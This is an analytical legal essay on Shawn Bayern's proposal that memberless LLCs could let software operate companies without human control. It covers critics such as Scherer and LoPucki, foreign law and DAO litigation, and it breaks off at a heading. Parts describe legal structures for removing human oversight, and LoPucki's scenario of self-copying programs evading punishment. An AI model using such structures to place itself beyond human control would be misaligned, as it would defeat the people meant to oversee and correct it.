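Nobody seriously disputes that one person can form an LLC, or that an LLC can own machines and copyrights. Bayern notes that the one-owner company was itself once controversial. Lawyers saw it as a loophole in statutes written for groups of investors, but courts generally tolerated it, and it is now common. This is decent evidence that business law accommodates unusual structures, although a one-owner company, unlike one with no members, still has someone who stands to gain from its profits.

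Lauren Scholz, a colleague of Bayern's, has argued that a contract deferring to an algorithm may be too indefinite for a court to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that a founder can make the operating agreement as definite as necessary.

The argument depends mostly on the founder's withdrawal, because until then the program has only as much authority as the founder allows it. Bayern's main critic, Matthew Scherer, disputes this step.

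The founder must also give up the profits, and withdrawing does not do this by itself. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (2006)* (2014) is a model statute that states may adopt and alter. Under its default rule, a member who leaves keeps any right to distributions as a "transferee", meaning someone with a claim to payments but no say in management. Unless the founder's agreement cancelled that right, the founder would still have a claim to whatever the company paid out after it had no members.

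### How an agreement can follow a program

Bayern (2016) wrote in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that "agreements are isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that they have the same structure. An algorithm is a set of rules for turning inputs into outputs, and an agreement is largely a set of rules about who must do what in which circumstances.

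Ordinary contracts already work this way. A buyer might agree to pay whatever a published price index shows on the first of each month. The index has no legal rights and neither side knows the figure when they sign, but that figure determines what the buyer owes. An operating agreement can give a program's output the same kind of effect, for example by requiring the company to make any purchase the program approves. This does not make the program a member or manager of the company.

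Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017) and apply it to almost any process with an observable result. One of their examples is a charity that gives its grants to whoever wins a formal vote of a crowd. Another is a perpetual digital library modelled on the Internet Archive, the nonprofit that preserves old web pages. The library's founder does not trust future staff to keep to the mission, so commits the money to software instead.

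The program need not be intelligent, because its output has legal effect only through the agreement. Bayern asks only that the system have verifiable states or output, which means roughly that the people dealing with it can tell what the output was. Even a coin toss could run a company on these terms, since the quality of the program affects how well the company does but not whether it is legally valid. He says existing software could act, for example, as a broker of cloud computing or as an escrow agent, which holds money until the parties have met agreed conditions.

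Corporations are less suitable than LLCs for this purpose. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template for many states' corporation laws, requires directors to be human. A corporation's shareholders can agree to do without a board, but Bayern notes in his 2016 article that the act does not list doing without shareholders among the agreements they can make. A general partnership, unlike an LLC, needs at least two partners to form and does not protect them from its debts.

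### What the statutes provide when the last member leaves

Bayern came to the question through a dispute about partnerships. The Revised Uniform Partnership Act defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons, but its rules on departing partners can leave only one partner. Two experts, Robert Hillman and Donald Weidner, debated in 2012 whether the partnership then survives. Bayern asked why an organization would need even one partner if one might be enough.

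His example of an innocent gap in membership is a family LLC, a common way to manage a family's wealth. The parents are the members, and when one dies the other becomes the sole member. When the survivor dies, any child who meets a certain condition has thirty days to choose to become a member. The company may have no members for up to thirty days, but nobody would expect it to vanish or its employees to stop work.

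The uniform act allows for such gaps. In the version that Bayern quoted, a company dissolves on "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". A dissolved company still exists, but it may carry on business only to wind up its affairs, by paying its debts and distributing whatever remains.

A founder who wanted a permanent zero-member LLC would therefore have to remove the 90-day rule in the operating agreement. Most of the act's rules are defaults, which apply only where the agreement has no term on the matter. One section lists what an agreement may not do, including "vary the causes of dissolution specified in Section 701(a)(4)". That provision covers dissolution by court order, on a member's application, for reasons such as fraud or oppression. The 90-day rule is in Section 701(a)(3), which is not on the list. Bayern concluded that setting up a perpetual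 LLC without members was "remarkably straightforward", though he allowed that the omission might be an oversight.

The official comments support him. The Uniform Law Commission treats every cause of dissolution in Section 701 as a default rule, except dissolution by court order and administrative dissolution by the state, and says that variations are common. By 2013 the drafters had revised the 90-day rule, and they still left it off the list. Under the revised wording, the company avoids dissolution if, within the 90 days, transferees with rights to most of the distributions agree to admit a new member and that person joins.

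This is good evidence that an agreement can lengthen or remove the 90-day period, but weaker evidence that the drafters would have accepted a company designed never to have a member again. They finished their revisions before Bayern's essay appeared, and the new wording is plainly meant to help a company find a replacement member.

It is also unclear how the agreement can stay in force when nobody who made it remains a member. The uniform act's comments link the agreement to membership, explaining that a company necessarily has an operating agreement once it exists and has a member. But the family LLC's agreement must remain in force during the gap, because the children can join only under its terms. If an agreement can last thirty days without members, it is hard to identify a later day when it must lapse.

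Delaware's rule is much less helpful to Bayern. Under the current text of the Delaware Code, a company dissolves "[a]t any time there are no members", with no initial period of grace. The company avoids this only if one of two things happens within 90 days "or such other period" as the agreement sets:

- The personal representative of the last member, such as an executor, agrees to continue the company and to become a member or nominate one.
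- A new member joins under a clause written specifically for a company that has run out of members.

In both cases the new membership takes effect from the moment the last membership ended, so the law treats the company as though it had never been without a member.

A founder could set the period at 1,000 years, but the exception still requires somebody to join eventually. Delaware's rule on dissolution by a vote of the members begins by allowing the agreement to provide otherwise, while the basic rule on having no members does not. The natural reading is that the agreement can extend the wait but cannot remove the need for a new member. An agreement may also set out how to revoke a dissolution, which might give a founder another route, but the statute's own procedure for reviving a company whose last member has left also ends with a new member joining.

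New York's act, as Bayern quotes it, starts with the same rule that a company dissolves at any time it has no members, with exceptions. The standard period is 180 days unless the operating agreement provides another. Bayern and colleagues read this as permission to remain memberless for as long as the agreement allows. The text clearly allows a company to have no members for a while, but their reading also requires an unlimited time to count as a "period".

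Virginia may be more promising. According to Bayern, its statute expressly mentions an LLC that starts with no members, and it sets no deadline, even by default, for replacing the last member who leaves. His argument is fairly strong under the uniform act, plausible in one or two other states, and weak in Delaware.

German lawyers have debated the same question since 1915, when Max Hachenburg argued that a company could survive indefinitely without members. The German limited company, the GmbH, on which many other countries modelled their own, can lose its only member by acquiring all of its own shares, for instance through inheritance. Bayern and colleagues report that some scholars think a GmbH without members is legally impossible, a few think it can last, and most think it may survive only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One objection to permanent survival is that a company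 with no members has no body capable of making decisions. Software weakens that objection, since a program can at least produce decisions, but it does not affect the objection that founders could use such companies to evade the separate German law of foundations.

### A storage broker signs a lease

Suppose a founder sets up a storage broker, run by a program, in a state that has adopted the uniform act. The program buys storage in bulk from large providers, resells it to small businesses, and makes $10,000 a month after costs. The operating agreement removes the 90-day rule and cancels the founder's right to distributions. It also commits the company to any contract the program signs with the company's digital signature. The founder transfers the program to the company and withdraws.

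The program then calculates that renting a small server room for $4,000 a month would be cheaper than buying so much storage from others. The landlord sends a lease, and the program signs it, making the LLC the tenant. Under a leading summary of American agency law, quoted in Bayern's 2016 article, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it, not an agent. The signature is therefore the company's own act, much as if it had used a rubber stamp. If the landlord insisted on a human signature, the company could pay somebody to sign for it.

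A year later a cooling unit leaks into the shop below, and the landlord sues the company for $60,000. The landlord's lawyer delivers the complaint to the company's registered agent, as in a suit against any other LLC. Someone then has to respond, or the court can enter a default judgment against the company. Bayern's simplest solution is to retain a lawyer at the outset, with power only to defend the company against lawsuits. A more sophisticated program could hire a lawyer when it needed one, as it hires people for other work.

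To answer a lawsuit, the program running the company must be able to recognize a genuine complaint. Bayern suggested that courts could sign their documents digitally so that software could authenticate them. He also imagined a bargain in which the state would permit such companies if they paid an annual fee, maintained a digital address for lawsuits, and either satisfied any judgment against them or stopped operating. He thought this was close to how states already treat LLCs, apart from the technology.

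If the landlord wins, the company owes $60,000 and has to pay from its own money and equipment. The company has no members to pursue, and limited liability would ordinarily have protected them anyway. The founder could be liable only for his or her own wrongdoing, such as carelessly writing a program that ignored warnings of a leak. Collecting from a bank account would be routine. But if the company held its savings in Bitcoin, the landlord would need the private key, and the company would have no director whom a judge could order to hand it over.

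### Two companies that own each other

Bayern also proposed a way to avoid the question of whether a company can exist with no members. He put it in a footnote to the 2016 article, and it works even under a statute that requires every LLC to have a member:

1. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and is at first the only member of each.
2. The founder gives them matching operating agreements that put a program in control.
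3. A becomes a member of B, and B becomes a member of A.
4. The founder withdraws from both.

Under this cross-ownership, each company is now the other's only member. Since each member is a legal person, neither the uniform act's 90-day limit on having no members nor Delaware's stricter rule applies, even though no human is a member of either company. If A distributes its profits, they go to B, and if B then distributes them, they return to A.

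Corporation law restricts similar arrangements. If a corporation controls a second company that holds the corporation's shares, the corporation's directors could in effect vote those shares to keep themselves in power. Delaware's corporation statute, which Bayern quotes, therefore bars the second company from voting them. LLC statutes typically have no such restriction. Bayern adds that the scheme does not need A or B to vote, because the operating agreements already settle how each company acts.

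Cross-ownership could let the program amend the limits that a founder wrote into the LLCs' agreements. By default, an LLC's sole member can rewrite its agreement. If A and B are each other's sole members and the program controls A, the program could direct A to rewrite B's agreement and B to rewrite A's. A founder who wanted to prevent this would have to restrict amendments in both agreements.

The pair is also fragile. Under the Uniform Law Commission's act, a company stops being a member of another when its own existence ends. If the state dissolved A and A finished winding up, B would lose its only member and the 90 days would begin. If the agreement allowed it, B's program could then form a new company and admit it as a member. A group of three or more companies, each with two others as members, would be sturdier.

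Bayern mentions a cruder alternative in which the company keeps human members but gives them no power. LLC law does not require members to control the company or benefit from it, so the agreement could make it practically impossible for them to interfere.

### Why one permissive state might be enough

The storage broker's founder can form the company in one state and do business in all of them. Under the internal affairs doctrine, an entity's internal governance follows the law of the place where it was formed. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the US Supreme Court described the doctrine as recognizing that only one state should have authority over a corporation's internal affairs. Without it, a company active in several states could face conflicting rules on who may vote or who is an owner.

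Bayern concluded that "[t]he permission of just a single state would be sufficient". On this argument, a New York court dealing with a Virginia LLC would apply Virginia law to decide whether the company may have no members. The company would ordinarily have to register in New York as a foreign (out-of-state) LLC, but registration does not change who a company's members are. According to Bayern's 2016 article, companies often neglect to register, and the main consequence is that they cannot sue in the state's courts until they do.

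Other states would also have difficulty ending the company. Most courts hold that only the state of formation can dissolve a company, as the Uniform Law Commission explains in its comments. A California court decided otherwise in 1965 and took charge of winding up a Delaware corporation's affairs.

The doctrine applies wherever a company operates, but only to relations among the company, its members and its managers. It does not settle whether the person or program that signed a lease could bind the company. The Uniform Law Commission leaves that question to ordinary agency law, usually that of the place where the lease was signed. The doctrine also does not exempt the storage broker from the local law on leaks.

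A sceptical judge might also doubt that having no members is an internal affair, because it could determine whether the company exists, which affects everyone who deals with it. New York's statute weakens that objection, because it applies the law of the place of formation to a foreign LLC's "organization" as well as its internal affairs. Still, courts developed the internal affairs doctrine for companies that had owners, and Bayern extends it to a situation those cases did not address.

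### What Bayern did not claim

Some of Bayern's titles overstate his arguments. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern (2019) wrote that software could get basic legal personhood "or at least a very close surrogate of it". "Surrogate" is the more accurate term. In his 2016 article, he accepts that autonomous systems are not legal persons under current law and argues only that they can emulate many of a legal person's rights in private law. His claim does not cover constitutional rights.

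The company would still face ordinary regulation. A storage broker with no members would need the same licences as its competitors and would have to file tax returns, regardless of how the tax authorities viewed a company without owners.

The state could also dissolve the company. Under the uniform act, it can dissolve an LLC administratively, typically for failing to pay fees or file reports, and no operating agreement can remove that power. Court-ordered dissolution is less of a threat, because the act's grounds for it require a member to apply and this company has no members. Bayern also accepted that legislatures could repeal the statutes his technique depends on.

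## Objections to the memberless company and the replies, 2016 to 2021

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who blogged about AI and the law, argued that Bayern had misread the LLC statutes and that courts would not let an LLC outlive its last member. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, agreed with Bayern's reading but thought the consequences could be catastrophic. European company lawyers examined whether Bayern's technique would work in countries where companies generally need a human director.

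### Scherer's reading of the statutes

Scherer followed three blog posts in 2017 with a longer statement of his case, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). His simplest argument is that New York's act defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". Bayern quotes that sentence in his 2019 essay, a point-by-point reply to Scherer.

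The definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same act describes how a company with no members can avoid dissolution. That section would be pointless if a company stopped being an LLC as soon as its last member left. Bayern also cites the Uniform Law Commission's instruction to its drafters, in place since 1953, not to put substantive provisions in definitions. New York did not take its act from the commission, so the instruction supports his argument only indirectly, but the argument hardly depends on it.

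Scherer's argument against the uniform act relies on the distinction between LLCs managed by their members and LLCs run by appointed managers. He argues that courts would not recognize a company with neither members nor managers. The argument fails because the act defines a member-managed company as any LLC that is not manager-managed. A company with neither therefore counts as member-managed, although the label sounds odd.

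Scherer also noticed that New York's act refers to a manager as "him or her". In 2017 he took this as a strong sign that managers had to be human. In a later article he called it a "legislative Freudian slip" that revealed an intention to keep humans in ultimate control. Bayern replies that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, and that legislators often use such pronouns carelessly. A Florida statute, for example, protects the right of a bank's creditor to have "his or her debts" paid, although many creditors are companies.

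Two of Scherer's other points rest on mistakes about business law. He argued that an operating agreement cannot change the rules on when a company must dissolve, because the uniform act does not expressly allow it. But the 90-day rule is a default that the agreement may change. He also quoted a 1934 New York decision that described a corporation's dissolution as its "utter extinction". The state's highest court reversed that decision a year later, and under modern statutes a dissolved company can still own property, sue and be sued while it winds up its affairs.

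Bayern argues from this that even if the founder's departure dissolved the company, the program could run the winding-up, which may take years. That would be little use to a founder who wanted the company to grow, and it is unclear who would receive the surplus if the company had no members and nobody else had a right to distributions.

Bayern's best evidence that legislators had thought about companies without members comes from "shelf" LLCs, which lawyers set up in advance and keep until a client needs one. The uniform act of 2006 provides for a company that will have no members when the state files its certificate, and one of the act's drafters described this as a deliberate choice. North Carolina once required "one or more initial members" and then dropped the requirement. Bayern accepts that a shelf company, which nobody expects to do business until it has a member, is different from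 a company that operates by itself.

### The purpose of a gap in membership

Scherer's argument from the purpose of the statutes is stronger, because the law has to deal with companies whose owners die. Rutledge (2021), in *Adding Insult to Death*, explains that a dead member's heirs have no right to take part in management unless the operating agreement gives them one, and that they can seldom cash out the investment. A sole owner's death can therefore leave a company without members for a time, as in Bayern's example of the family LLC. *Section 29-804.01* of the District of Columbia's LLC law provides for a new member to join within 90 days after the company loses its last one.

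Gaps of this kind are common, which helps Bayern's case, but the law allows them so that somebody has time to fill them. The heirs also normally keep a claim to distributions, so the company is not ownerless as it would be under his design. Bayern and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the technique would indefinitely preserve a state that the law had intended to be temporary, and asked whether rules meant for the last phase of a company's life were a suitable basis for anything so important. They also pointed out that temporary legal arrangements have become permanent before.

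How much the purpose matters depends on the state. Under the uniform act, a court that refused to honour a change to the 90-day rule would have to add a limit that the act does not contain. According to Bayern, more than twenty states base their LLC laws on that act, although states can alter it when they adopt it. In New York, the agreement can set its own period, which Bayern has suggested could be a million years. *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a note by Powell, a Duke law student, accepts that reading. A judge could reject it without straining the text very far, because a million years is far longer than anyone would need to find a new member. In Delaware, Scherer ought to win, because the statute requires somebody to join eventually.

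Bayern therefore has the better textual argument under the uniform act, and Scherer's definitions don't change that. The main uncertainty is whether judges would apply the text as written when its drafters probably never imagined the result.

### Whether a court would find the result absurd

Courts sometimes depart from the literal meaning of a statute to avoid an absurd result, and Scherer expected them to do so here. Bayern regards this as the main point of the criticism. He says he would happily abandon a literal reading that led to bad results, but he thinks a judge would need a substantive reason to do so, such as harm to somebody, and that strangeness alone is not enough.

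He also asks how the question would reach a court. Suppose an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that no human is behind the company. They may dislike living next to a robot's house, but it is hard to see how it has legally wronged them. The seller received the full price. If a judge declared the company dissolved, returning the house to the seller would give him a windfall, and nobody else has an obvious claim to it.

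The example suits Bayern's argument because everyone in it has been treated fairly. A founder's heirs would be more plausible challengers. They could claim the company's assets for the founder's estate by arguing that the founder never validly withdrew or that the company dissolved afterwards. Like Peter Thellusson's family, they would have a motive to sue and a remedy to ask for.

Bayern and colleagues cite American courts' tolerance of one-owner companies and the English case of *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), in which the House of Lords recognized a one-person company although lawyers had widely believed that Parliament did not intend to allow one. *Salomon* is a useful precedent because the judges gave more weight to the statute's wording and commercial reality than to its supposed purpose. Its support is limited, however, because the judges were dealing with an established business practice,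 and the memberless company run by software was still a proposal in 2019.

Bayern also argues that an idea cannot be absurd if serious people have debated it for decades. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum examined legal personhood for AI in 1992, and the European Parliament later suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. These examples help Bayern less than he thinks, because people who propose a new legal status for robots usually assume that the law does not already provide one.

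### Members who can never act

Even if every LLC had to have a member, a founder could make the requirement almost meaningless through cross-ownership. Bayern's 2019 essay offers another method, which is to give the company many members who cannot agree on anything.

The founder recruits 1,000 people with little connection to each other and pays each a nominal sum to become a member. The operating agreement puts the program in charge and requires 990 members to approve any new business decision or amendment. The founder then pays 20 of them to promise always to vote no. If they keep their promises, at most 980 members can vote yes, so the members cannot interfere with the program. Corporate law in the early and mid-twentieth century discouraged such voting agreements, but modern statutes expressly permit them.

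A less dramatic version needs only four people who support the project and remain members. They agree that the program will run the company unless all four decide otherwise, and they sign separate contracts promising not to interfere. Bayern thinks this is much better than leaving one founder as sole member, because a sole member could normally rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money.

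Members who cannot outvote a program can still ask a court to dissolve the company. The uniform act allows this when it is no longer reasonably practicable to carry on under the operating agreement, and the agreement cannot remove that ground. Bayern proposes that members promise in a side contract not to apply, but a judge might question whether a side contract can do what the operating agreement may not. Bayern is right that courts rarely dissolve a company because its members are deadlocked. A New York appellate court has held that the test is whether the company can still achieve its purpose under its operating agreement. If the agreement leaves every decision to a program, the company can carry on while its members disagree.

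This arrangement is a fairly persuasive way to keep a program in charge. It does less to remove human owners, because 1,000 members would ordinarily have a right to the company's distributions. The founder would also have to cancel that right and find members willing to accept only a small payment.

Bayern also points out that a founder could lie and name a member who doesn't exist. LLCs do not ordinarily file their operating agreements with the state, so the lie might go unnoticed for years. This is a fair warning about enforcement, but it doesn't affect whether the law permits a memberless company. A program that held its property through a false document would also be vulnerable if someone discovered the lie.

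### Court decisions on LLCs without members

American judges have discussed memberless LLCs while deciding whether a case belonged in federal court. Federal courts can hear many state-law disputes only if the opposing parties are citizens of different states, and an LLC takes its citizenship from its members. A judge may therefore have to find out who an LLC's members are, and sometimes whether it has any.

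In *Hellerstein v. Desert Lifestyles* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Nevada considered the citizenship of an LLC formed under California's version of the uniform act. *The Memberless LLC And Diversity*, a post on a California corporate law blog, quotes Judge Richard Boulware's conclusion that the act has no procedure for creating an LLC without members. He accepted that a company might lose its members later, "presumably to death, inactivity or abandonment", and pointed to the section on dissolution. The blogger was at first inclined to disagree, because in California an LLC comes into existence when the state files its articles, but then found support for the judge in provisions that refer to a company having one or more members "upon formation".

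The decision weakens Bayern's argument from shelf companies, at least in California. It does not affect his main technique, because the founder in that technique starts as a member and withdraws later.

A federal judge in Pennsylvania addressed the same problem in *State Farm v. Electrolux* in 2019. According to Tort Talk's *Federal Court Dismisses Case Against LLC On Jurisdictional Grounds* (2019), he noted that an LLC with no members is "stateless", meaning it has no citizenship for this purpose. If other courts agree, a memberless company would usually have to bring or defend ordinary contract and injury claims in state court. The remark helps Bayern a little, because the judge said such a company lacks citizenship and did not suggest that it had ceased to exist.

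Neither case involved a company run by software, and neither judge ruled on how long a company can last without members. The cases show that memberless LLCs can come up in ordinary litigation, but they are weak evidence of how a court would treat an LLC designed to stay memberless.

### LoPucki's three problems

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepted that Bayern had shown how anyone could give a program legal personhood through an LLC. He defined an algorithmic entity as a legal entity with no human controller. In his view, the company matters because it gives the program an identity, so people can trade with the company, work for it and take its money without knowing that a program is in charge. The company can also form other companies and put other programs in control of them.

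LoPucki credited a memberless company controlled by a program with a long list of rights, including privacy, equal protection, freedom of speech and spending on political campaigns. Bayern and colleagues were less certain what a court would do. It might grant the company every right that other companies have, as LoPucki assumed. It might grant none, on the theory that companies have constitutional rights only because humans act through them. Or it might decide right by right, and protect the company's property while refusing to let it influence elections.

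He identified three problems for anyone who wants to keep humans in control of companies: dispersion, mobility and detection.

Dispersion means that the opportunity exists in many types of entity besides the LLC. LoPucki argues that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of entity in most countries, including Delaware corporations and partnerships. If so, a legislature that closed the gap in its LLC act would leave many other gaps open. This claim goes well beyond Bayern, who thought corporations were much less suitable than LLCs.

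Mobility means that someone can copy the program to a server abroad, transfer its money, and move the company's legal home to a place with looser rules. American states compete for the fees that companies pay to form there. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, called this competition "the genius of American corporate law" because it encourages states to respond to what investors want. LoPucki thinks it leads to "no meaningful regulation at all", since companies can choose their regulator and would prefer not to have one. Bayern had told founders that one permissive state would be enough, which LoPucki saw as a problem for regulators.

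Powell observes that legislatures could easily amend their LLC acts to prevent algorithmic entities. An amendment in one state would achieve little, however, because an entity could move to another. But LoPucki's conclusion that governments would find regulation "virtually impossible" is too strong for the United States, where Congress could impose one rule on every state. Other countries might not cooperate with attempts to evade regulation either. Bayern and colleagues thought it unclear how far one country would tolerate novel uses of another's business forms, because countries recognize foreign companies on the assumption that they know what those companies are for.

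The detection problem is harder to answer. When LoPucki wrote, most American states would form a company without learning who controlled it. A state that didn't know who controlled a company could not know whether a human did, so a ban on algorithmic control would have been difficult to enforce. Bayern agreed about the facts and used the secrecy of operating agreements to argue that courts could not stop his technique even if they wanted to.

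### The claim about crime

LoPucki expected algorithmic entities to prosper "first and most" in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities. He reasoned that police cannot arrest an entity without a body, and prison cannot deter it. It can also copy itself, so it can pursue a plan even if one copy will probably be destroyed. He imagined a program that matched customers with human assassins, hid behind an anonymous LLC and laundered its fees through layers of shell companies. He took this idea from other writers' speculation about autonomous businesses, and his introduction gives no example of an algorithmic entity that had committed a crime.

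The argument combines two advantages, one of which, secrecy, is available to any criminal who forms an anonymous company. LoPucki himself lists money launderers, corrupt officials and organized criminals among those who already benefit from it. Removing the last member adds little concealment if the state never knew who the members were.

Immunity from punishment is a more distinctive advantage. The threat of prison deters a human owner but not a program. A court can still seize a company's bank account, and the state can dissolve the company, but stopping one company this way doesn't deter the next copy of the program. Police could arrest the human assassins in LoPucki's example as easily as any others, though the assassins might have no boss to identify.

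He gives less attention in his introduction to why anyone would set up such a business. Most criminals want money, and a founder who really gave up control and profits would get none from the crimes. A founder who kept a secret way to collect would be an ordinary criminal with an automated business, and investigators could follow the payments. That leaves founders with political or destructive motives, founders who were careless about what they released, and programs that formed companies for themselves.

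Legal personhood is also most useful to a business that obeys the law. A company can enforce its contracts, but no court would help an assassination broker collect its fee. A company has a registered agent and property that creditors can reach, while a program that kept its money in Bitcoin would have neither. Money laundering is the important exception, because at some point a criminal usually needs to spend the money under a respectable name.

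LoPucki is probably right that companies would make a dangerous program more dangerous by giving it access to banks, landlords and employees. His claim that such companies would do best in crime is much less convincing.

### Where the law insists on a member or a human director

The Swiss lawyer Daniel Häusermann tested Bayern's technique against Swiss law. His *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* responded to Bayern's article on modern business-entity law, and he then joined Bayern and four other scholars in the 2017 study of American, German, Swiss and British law. They found nothing in the other three countries as flexible as the American LLC. The table shows the law as they described it in 2017.

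| Vehicle | Members | Humans who must hold office |
|---|---|---|
| US LLC under the uniform act | None, if the agreement removes the 90-day rule and Bayern is right | None |
| German GmbH | One to form it; most scholars accept a company with none only for a transitional period | All directors |
| Swiss stock corporation or limited company | At least one | At least one director or managing officer |
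| Swiss foundation | It cannot have any | A board of at least three |
| UK company | One is enough | At least one director |
| UK limited liability partnership | At least two, which may be companies | None |

Bayern's routes to a memberless company would not work under Swiss law. A corporation cannot own all of its own shares, because it may not vote them and nobody would be left to vote at the annual meeting. For the same reason, a subsidiary cannot own its parent. Only humans may sit on the board, and they cannot give up supreme oversight of the business.

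Swiss directors may delegate day-to-day management, and nothing expressly forbids them to delegate it to software. Directors who properly delegate to human managers are liable only for choosing, instructing or supervising those managers badly. If they delegated to a program instead, courts might deny them that protection and hold them responsible for its decisions as if they were their own. A shareholder could promise to cover a director's losses, but a company designed to have no human owner might struggle to find a shareholder able and willing to do so. The risk of personal liability makes a Swiss director a more serious check on the program than a member paid to vote no.

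The Swiss foundation looks more promising, since it is a fund dedicated to a purpose and never has members. It may run a business, and its purpose may be eccentric. It needs beneficiaries, but they can be the general public. In a 2001 case about a foundation that existed to preserve its own business, the Federal Supreme Court treated everyone with a stake in the business as a beneficiary. A foundation whose software maintained a public archive would probably meet the requirement. A foundation that ran an AI system purely for the system's own sake might fail because it benefited nobody. English judges had a similar objection to purpose trusts. A government authority also supervises Swiss foundations permanently.

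In Britain, a program cannot run an ordinary company alone, because the company must have a human director. A limited liability partnership (LLP) is more flexible because it has no board, its members can agree privately on how to run it, and those members can be companies. Two companies could form an LLP and agree to treat a program's acts as the LLP's own. If they were British companies, each would still need a human director, but that person could stay out of the LLP's daily business.

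Both members might also withdraw at the same time. Under British law, a member who lets an LLP carry on for more than six months with fewer than two members becomes personally liable, but this rule applies to nobody if no members remain. No provision ends the LLP automatically, but its creditors could ask a court to wind it up even if it were solvent. It would also have no members to sign its accounts, and the registrar could eventually strike it off for failing to file them. Bayern and colleagues considered the arrangement unlikely to be stable.

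Even if a GmbH could survive without members, German law would allow only humans to be its directors. The joint study mentions a constitutional challenge to such restrictions, but Germany's Constitutional Court had upheld a similar rule in January 2016.

These findings make LoPucki's account of dispersion look overstated. None of the German, Swiss or British companies in the study could lawfully operate with software alone in charge. His claim is more plausible if AI control includes cases where a human director signs whatever the program produces. Bayern and colleagues expected that directors who consulted a useful system every day might gradually stop questioning it, as drivers do with a car that steers itself.

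Critics also worried that a company without members could become impossible to change. The founder's instructions might make sense in one decade and do damage in the next, and nobody would have the authority to amend them. The program could hire a programmer to update it, but that programmer might then be the only human with any real influence over the company. Company law imposes duties on directors and managers but almost none on programmers.

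### Bayern and Reyes in 2021

By 2021 Bayern was putting more effort into explaining why anyone would want such organizations. *Autonomous Organizations*, a book-length version of his argument, presents organizations without people as an opportunity for useful new dealings between software and the law, and argues that they are less frightening than they sound. His 2019 essay had already described one possible use, a fund whose software awards grants to anyone who produces a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The donors might not trust one another to choose the winners, and the winners would benefit without becoming members.

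Bayern (2021), in *Business Law Beyond Business*, extended the argument from companies to private agreements in general. He suggested that modern LLC law in effect lets a contract act as a legal entity, whether or not there is a business behind it. He added that he did not oppose mandatory rules on how entities are governed, so someone could accept his account of the present statutes and still support a law requiring every LLC to have a human member.

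Carla Reyes, a law professor at Southern Methodist University in Texas, reported in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021) that several states had changed their business laws to accommodate companies operated entirely through computer code. International civil society groups were also working on a model law that would give such decentralized businesses a corporate or similar status. One of the early state laws, a Vermont statute that Bayern had cited against Scherer, created a type of LLC that could be governed "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology".

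Such statutes make it harder for a judge to call software control absurd, at least in the states that passed them. They also give Bayern's critics a new argument. If a legislature has created a special kind of LLC for software and attached conditions to it, a court may doubt that the ordinary LLC already allowed software control without conditions.

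## Ownerless entities in the crypto economy, 2017 to 2026

States passed laws for companies run through code because people who already had money at stake wanted them. Since the late 2010s, many cryptocurrency projects have organized themselves as decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). A DAO keeps its rules and money in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared ledger like Bitcoin's. The project issues tokens, token holders vote on proposals, and the code carries out the result. Many founders wanted no owner in the usual sense, partly because they thought users should run the project together and partly because regulators can fine an owner.

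### Treasuries with no legal entity

Some projects operated without a legal entity. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a company called bZeroX, whose software let the public make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. The company had not registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar trading. In August 2021 bZeroX handed control of the software to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO. Kistner told supporters that if regulators then asked the founders to comply, the founders could do nothing because they had given everything to the community.

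This resembles the last step of Bayern's technique, in which the founder withdraws, except that Bean and Kistner left no company behind. In September 2022 the CFTC settled with them and bZeroX for $250,000 and sued the DAO separately. The agency delivered the complaint through a help chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick, of the federal court in San Francisco, accepted this as service after the CFTC had also served the two founders, who held tokens. He treated the DAO as an unincorporated association. In California, a group qualifies as one if it shares a purpose, it acts under a common name, and fairness requires the law to recognize it.

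In June 2023 Judge Orrick entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO because nobody had appeared in court to defend it. He held that the DAO was a "person" under the federal commodities statute and had violated it, and he ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. The judgment is a fairly weak precedent because nobody contested the merits, although several crypto groups had argued against letting the CFTC sue the DAO in this way.

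*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) involved a much larger project. Lido's software pools its customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and earns rewards by using it to help run that network. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens, lost money, and sued the DAO and four investment firms, arguing that the tokens were unregistered securities. A company affiliated with Lido replied that nobody could sue the DAO because it was not a legal entity.

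Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same federal court, refused to dismiss the case against the DAO. In California, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are general partners, whether or not they meant to form a partnership. Chhabria held that Samuels had plausibly described a partnership and that three of the four firms (Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly) were plausibly partners in it. He dismissed the claim against the fourth. A judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling established that a DAO could be a partnership but left open whether Lido was one.

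Both judges found a defendant by looking for the people behind the code. An association needs a group, and a partnership needs at least two co-owners. If a program held money after its founders had left, and no token holders voted on what it did, neither theory would apply to anyone, so the rulings are poor guides to wealth that software alone controls. They did frighten token holders, because general partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts. Miles Jennings and David Kerr, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act*, warned that treating DAOs as partnerships would expose their members to "untenable tax risk and legal liability". Jennings was a lawyer for the crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz, which had a direct interest in the question.

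### The Cayman foundation company

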